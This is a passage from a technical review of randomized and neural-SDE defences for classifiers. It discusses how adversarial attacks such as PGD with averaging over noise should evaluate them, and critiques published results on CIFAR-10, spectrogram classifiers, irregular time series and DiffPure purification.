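| None | 82.3% | 48.6% | 45.3% | 43.7% | 1× |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 80.7% | 57.9% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 22× |
| One random edit per run | 62.1% | 58.9% | 53.9% | 54.3% | 1.3× |
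| Average of six networks | 83.9% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 6.5× |

The average of six networks beat adversarial training under five of the six attacks Han tried, with higher clean accuracy and less than a third of the training time. But Han compared it with a single adversarially trained network. Averaging usually raises accuracy by itself, and Han did not test an average of adversarially trained networks.

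Han's explanation for the benefit raises a more serious doubt. The attack computes its gradient under one random edit, and the classifier then applies a different one, so the perturbation no longer lines up with the gradient under the new edit. This makes a simple attack less effective, but it does not show that harmful perturbations are rarer.

### Why an attack has to average over randomness

In a random classifier, the gradient that PGD follows changes with every draw of the noise ω. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to look for a perturbation that raises the average loss:

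$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[L\big(f(x+\delta,\omega),\,y\big)\big]$$

In practice, the evaluator runs the classifier many times on the same input and averages the gradients.

Suppose the gradient for one reading averages 0.1 but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the right direction only 54% of the time. Averaging 400 runs cuts the standard deviation to 0.05, and the direction is then right 98% of the time. The same perturbations fool the classifier in both cases, but finding them takes 400 times as much computation per step. A test that uses too few runs therefore overestimates robust accuracy. Evaluators can guard against this by increasing the number of runs until the accuracy stops falling.

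Han does not mention averaging over the random edits, so the scores for the random defences may be too high. The error is hard to estimate because a long attack draws new noise at every step, which does some of the averaging. Han's PGD attack used steps of 0.0005. In the example, 1,000 such steps without averaging would move the reading about 0.04 in the harmful direction, less than half of the 0.1 allowed.

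Randomness can also give real protection, as the certificates from randomized smoothing show. Without a certificate, we need a test that averages over the noise to distinguish real protection from a gradient that is merely hard for an attack to follow.

### A classifier with noise in its layers

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural SDE*, built noise into an image classifier. They started from a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the hidden state h, the list of numbers that the network passes from layer to layer. With many small corrections, the network behaves like an ODE. Adding noise turns it into an SDE:

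$$dh_t=f(h_t,t)\,dt+G(h_t,t)\,dB_t$$

The neural network f supplies the corrections, B is Brownian motion, and G sets the size of the noise. The hidden state h starts as the image after one convolution layer, and at the final time a linear classifier turns it into a label. Liu and colleagues tried noise of a fixed size, noise proportional to h, and noise proportional to f. The last imitates dropout, a common training method that switches off parts of a network at random. They kept the noise on during testing and averaged the outputs of several runs.

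Their theoretical argument compares the hidden states for a clean image and an attacked one, using the same random noise for both. Let ε be the difference between the two states and L the limit on how strongly f can magnify differences. For noise proportional to h, with strength σ, they show that

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\log\|\varepsilon_t\|\ \le\ -\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}-L\Big)$$

with probability one. If σ² is greater than 2L, the difference eventually shrinks towards zero, so the perturbation dies out on its way through the network.

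For example, suppose h is a single number and f(h) = h, so L is 1. Without noise, a difference of 0.01 grows to 0.20 after 3 units of time. With σ = 2, a typical run shrinks the same difference to 0.0005, but a few runs magnify it so much that the average over all runs is still 0.20.

A bigger problem is that the result holds for any two starting states, however far apart. If the condition holds and the equation runs for long enough, the difference between an image of a frog and an image of a truck also shrinks towards zero, and the classifier can no longer tell them apart. A useful network must remove small differences while preserving large ones, and the theorem does not show that noise does this. Liu and colleagues recognise that too much noise would remove the useful features, and they use experiments to check that this does not happen.

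On CIFAR-10, dropout-style noise raised clean accuracy from 81.63% to 84.55%. On corrupted images, it added 3.0 to 3.4 points at each of five severity levels. These gains are about as large as the gain on clean images, so the noisy network seems to be a better classifier in general but not especially resistant to corruption. On corrupted TinyImageNet images, the networks with and without noise were within a point of each other, and the noisy one was slightly worse at the two highest severities.

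Liu and colleagues also attacked the networks with PGD on three image datasets. Both kinds of noise they tested improved accuracy under attack, and dropout-style noise helped more. But they present the results only as curves, describe the attack as ℓ∞ in the text and ℓ2 in the caption, and do not mention averaging over the noise. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement would remain under a stronger evaluation.

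### Noise compared with ordinary augmentation

Some of the benefit of noise comes from reducing overfitting, which ordinary augmentation also does. In *Stochasticity in Neural ODEs*, Oganesyan, Volokhova and Vetrov (2020) compared the two by training matching networks with and without noise, on original and augmented images. They repeated each experiment five times. The table gives clean accuracy, with the neural SDE's predictions averaged over 20 runs.

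| Dataset | ODE, original images | SDE, original images | ODE, augmented images | SDE, augmented images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 87.0% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 65.7% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 36.8% | 40.6% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

Without augmentation, noise added between 2.0 and 3.8 points. Augmentation alone added between 5.9 and 13.3 points, and adding noise on top of it made almost no difference. The best noise strength for CIFAR-10 also fell from 0.79 to 0.2 with augmentation. Oganesyan and colleagues advise against using continuous models for image classification because ordinary residual networks classify images better and more efficiently.

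They did not test the networks against adversarial attacks, so their results do not rule out an effect on adversarial robustness. The results do show that a fair test of a noisy classifier has to compare it with an ordinary classifier trained on augmented images.

Switching the noise off after training usually worked about as well as averaging several noisy runs, but on augmented TinyImageNet images it lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 37.4%. An evaluator who removes the noise to get a clear gradient may therefore be testing a substantially different classifier.

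### Noisy signals and missing readings

Oganesyan and colleagues suggested that neural SDEs might be more useful where augmentation is difficult. Signal processing could be such a field, and two studies report large or moderate gains there. The main tests in both studies use random noise.

In *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Robust and Explainable Analysis*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2023) classified 18 electronic devices by the faint electrical signals they emit. They cut the recordings into half-second pieces and turned each into a spectrogram, an image of how the strength of each frequency changes over time. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and a version with noise in its layers, then added Gaussian noise to the test images. The table gives the average F1 score (from 0 to 1) over the 18 devices.

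| Standard deviation of added noise | ResNet-50 | Noisy version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.93 |

The noisy version is worse on clean recordings but much better on the noisiest ones. At the highest noise level, the ordinary network assigned nearly every recording to the same device, which suggests that the images no longer resembled anything in its training set. Adding Gaussian noise to its training images would be a simple remedy, but Jha and colleagues do not report results for a network trained that way. The experiment therefore shows that training with some kind of noise can help greatly, but not that the noise has to be added throughout the layers.

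It is also weak evidence of robustness to deliberate attack. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, training for stability under Gaussian noise gave almost no protection against PGD. Jha and colleagues describe the adversarial robustness of networks trained on these signals as an open problem.

*Improving Robustness of Spectrogram Classifiers with Neural Stochastic Differential Equations* (2024) compares a ConvNeXt network with a neural SDE version of it in a small attack test. The data were electrical waveforms of 16 kinds, injected into a building's wiring and measured at several points. The SDE version was less accurate on ordinary test data (82.88% compared with 87.20%) but more accurate at six of the eight levels of random noise. At an intensity of 0.25, for example, its accuracy was 40.62%, compared with 25.00% for the original network.

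The test used the first of AutoAttack's four attacks, with an ℓ2 budget. At a budget of 0.05, the SDE version had 21.88% accuracy and the ordinary network had 0%. At 0.1, the SDE version's accuracy was 3.12%, below the 6.25% expected from guessing, and at 0.15 it was 0%.

All the scores for noise and attacks are multiples of 1/32, so the researchers may have tested only 32 spectrograms. In that case, 21.88% is seven correct answers. They also don't mention averaging over the classifier's noise. They call the results preliminary and consider the accuracy under noise and attack too low to be reliable.

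*Stable Neural Stochastic Differential Equations in Analyzing Irregular Time Series Data*, by Oh, Lim and Kim (2024), studied missing readings. They found that a neural SDE can fail to train properly when unrestricted networks supply both the drift and the noise, and they proposed three restricted forms. In the most accurate form, the noise is proportional to the hidden state, as in one of Liu and colleagues' models. They tested it on 30 datasets, removing up to 70% of the readings.

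| Model | None missing | 30% missing | 50% missing | 70% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (an older type of recurrent network) | 67.2% | 62.1% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| Neural CDE | 70.9% | 70.6% | 69.6% | 66.5% |
| Unrestricted neural SDE | 52.6% | 50.8% | 51.7% | 51.2% |
| Neural SDE with proportional noise | 72.7% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

The restricted model was the most accurate at every level and lost only 2.4 points when 70% of the readings were missing. But most of its advantage over the basic unrestricted model came from a smooth curve drawn through the readings. A basic neural SDE receives the data only through its starting state. Oh and colleagues also fed the model this curve, so that it could use new information as the equation ran. Averaged over all four levels, the curve raised the unrestricted model's accuracy from 51.6% to 68.8% and the restricted model's from 51.7% to 71.7%.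 The form of the noise therefore accounts for about three points of the advantage.

Oh and colleagues also prove that the restricted models' outputs change little when the input data shift. For proportional noise, the proof again requires σ² > 2L, and the bound shrinks towards zero as the equation runs for longer. The bound has the same weakness as Liu and colleagues' result, because a model that gives every input nearly the same output would also satisfy it. The experiments involve no attacker, and missing readings are a very different problem from readings altered to cause a mistake.

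### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. This defence cleans each image before an ordinary network classifies it. It adds some noise to the image, as in the early part of a diffusion model's forward process, and then runs the reverse SDE to remove the noise.

The noise is meant to mask the attacker's small changes while leaving the object recognisable. Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise always reduces the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images. Suppose each image is a single number, clean images are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the attacker shifts them all by 0.25. The divergence is 0.25²/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.125. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the variance from 0.25 to 1.25, and the divergence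 falls to 0.025.

Noise blurs the difference between frogs and trucks in the same way, so DiffPure has to stop adding noise early. To defend against attacks of size 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it runs only the first tenth of the noising process and then removes the noise in about 100 small steps.

These steps make DiffPure hard to evaluate because an attacker who knows the defence needs the gradient through the whole process. Nie and colleagues computed this gradient with a second SDE to avoid storing every step. Under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ perturbations, they reported robust accuracy up to 5.44 points higher than adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet.

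The second SDE gives the right gradient only if its numerical errors are small, and Kidger and colleagues had already found a similar method too inaccurate for their own training. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) replaces the second SDE with a stand-in for the cleaning process, and the attack can compute gradients directly through this stand-in. Chen and colleagues found a drop of almost 27 points with exact gradients, which suggests that much of DiffPure's apparent advantage over adversarial training had come from inaccurate gradients.

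DiffPure's randomness also makes it hard to test. It draws new noise each time it cleans an image, so even an exact gradient describes only one run, and a reliable attack has to average over many. Each run uses the diffusion network about 100 times, so the test takes a great deal of computation. Nie and colleagues did average over the noise when they compared DiffPure with earlier purification methods, but that attack only approximated the gradient. A convincing evaluation needs accurate gradients and enough averaging in the same attack.

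Classifiers that use the internal features of a frozen diffusion model, as Yagoda and colleagues proposed in 2025, need the same kind of test. A diffusion model normally computes these features from an image with random noise added, so they can differ between runs. Huang and colleagues found that the robust accuracy of this approach dropped when the attack averaged over the noise. Their own method uses the diffusion model's features to guide the classifier only during training. The finished network gives the same output for an image every time, as do ordinary networks trained on diffusion-generated images, so AutoAttack can test both without averaging.
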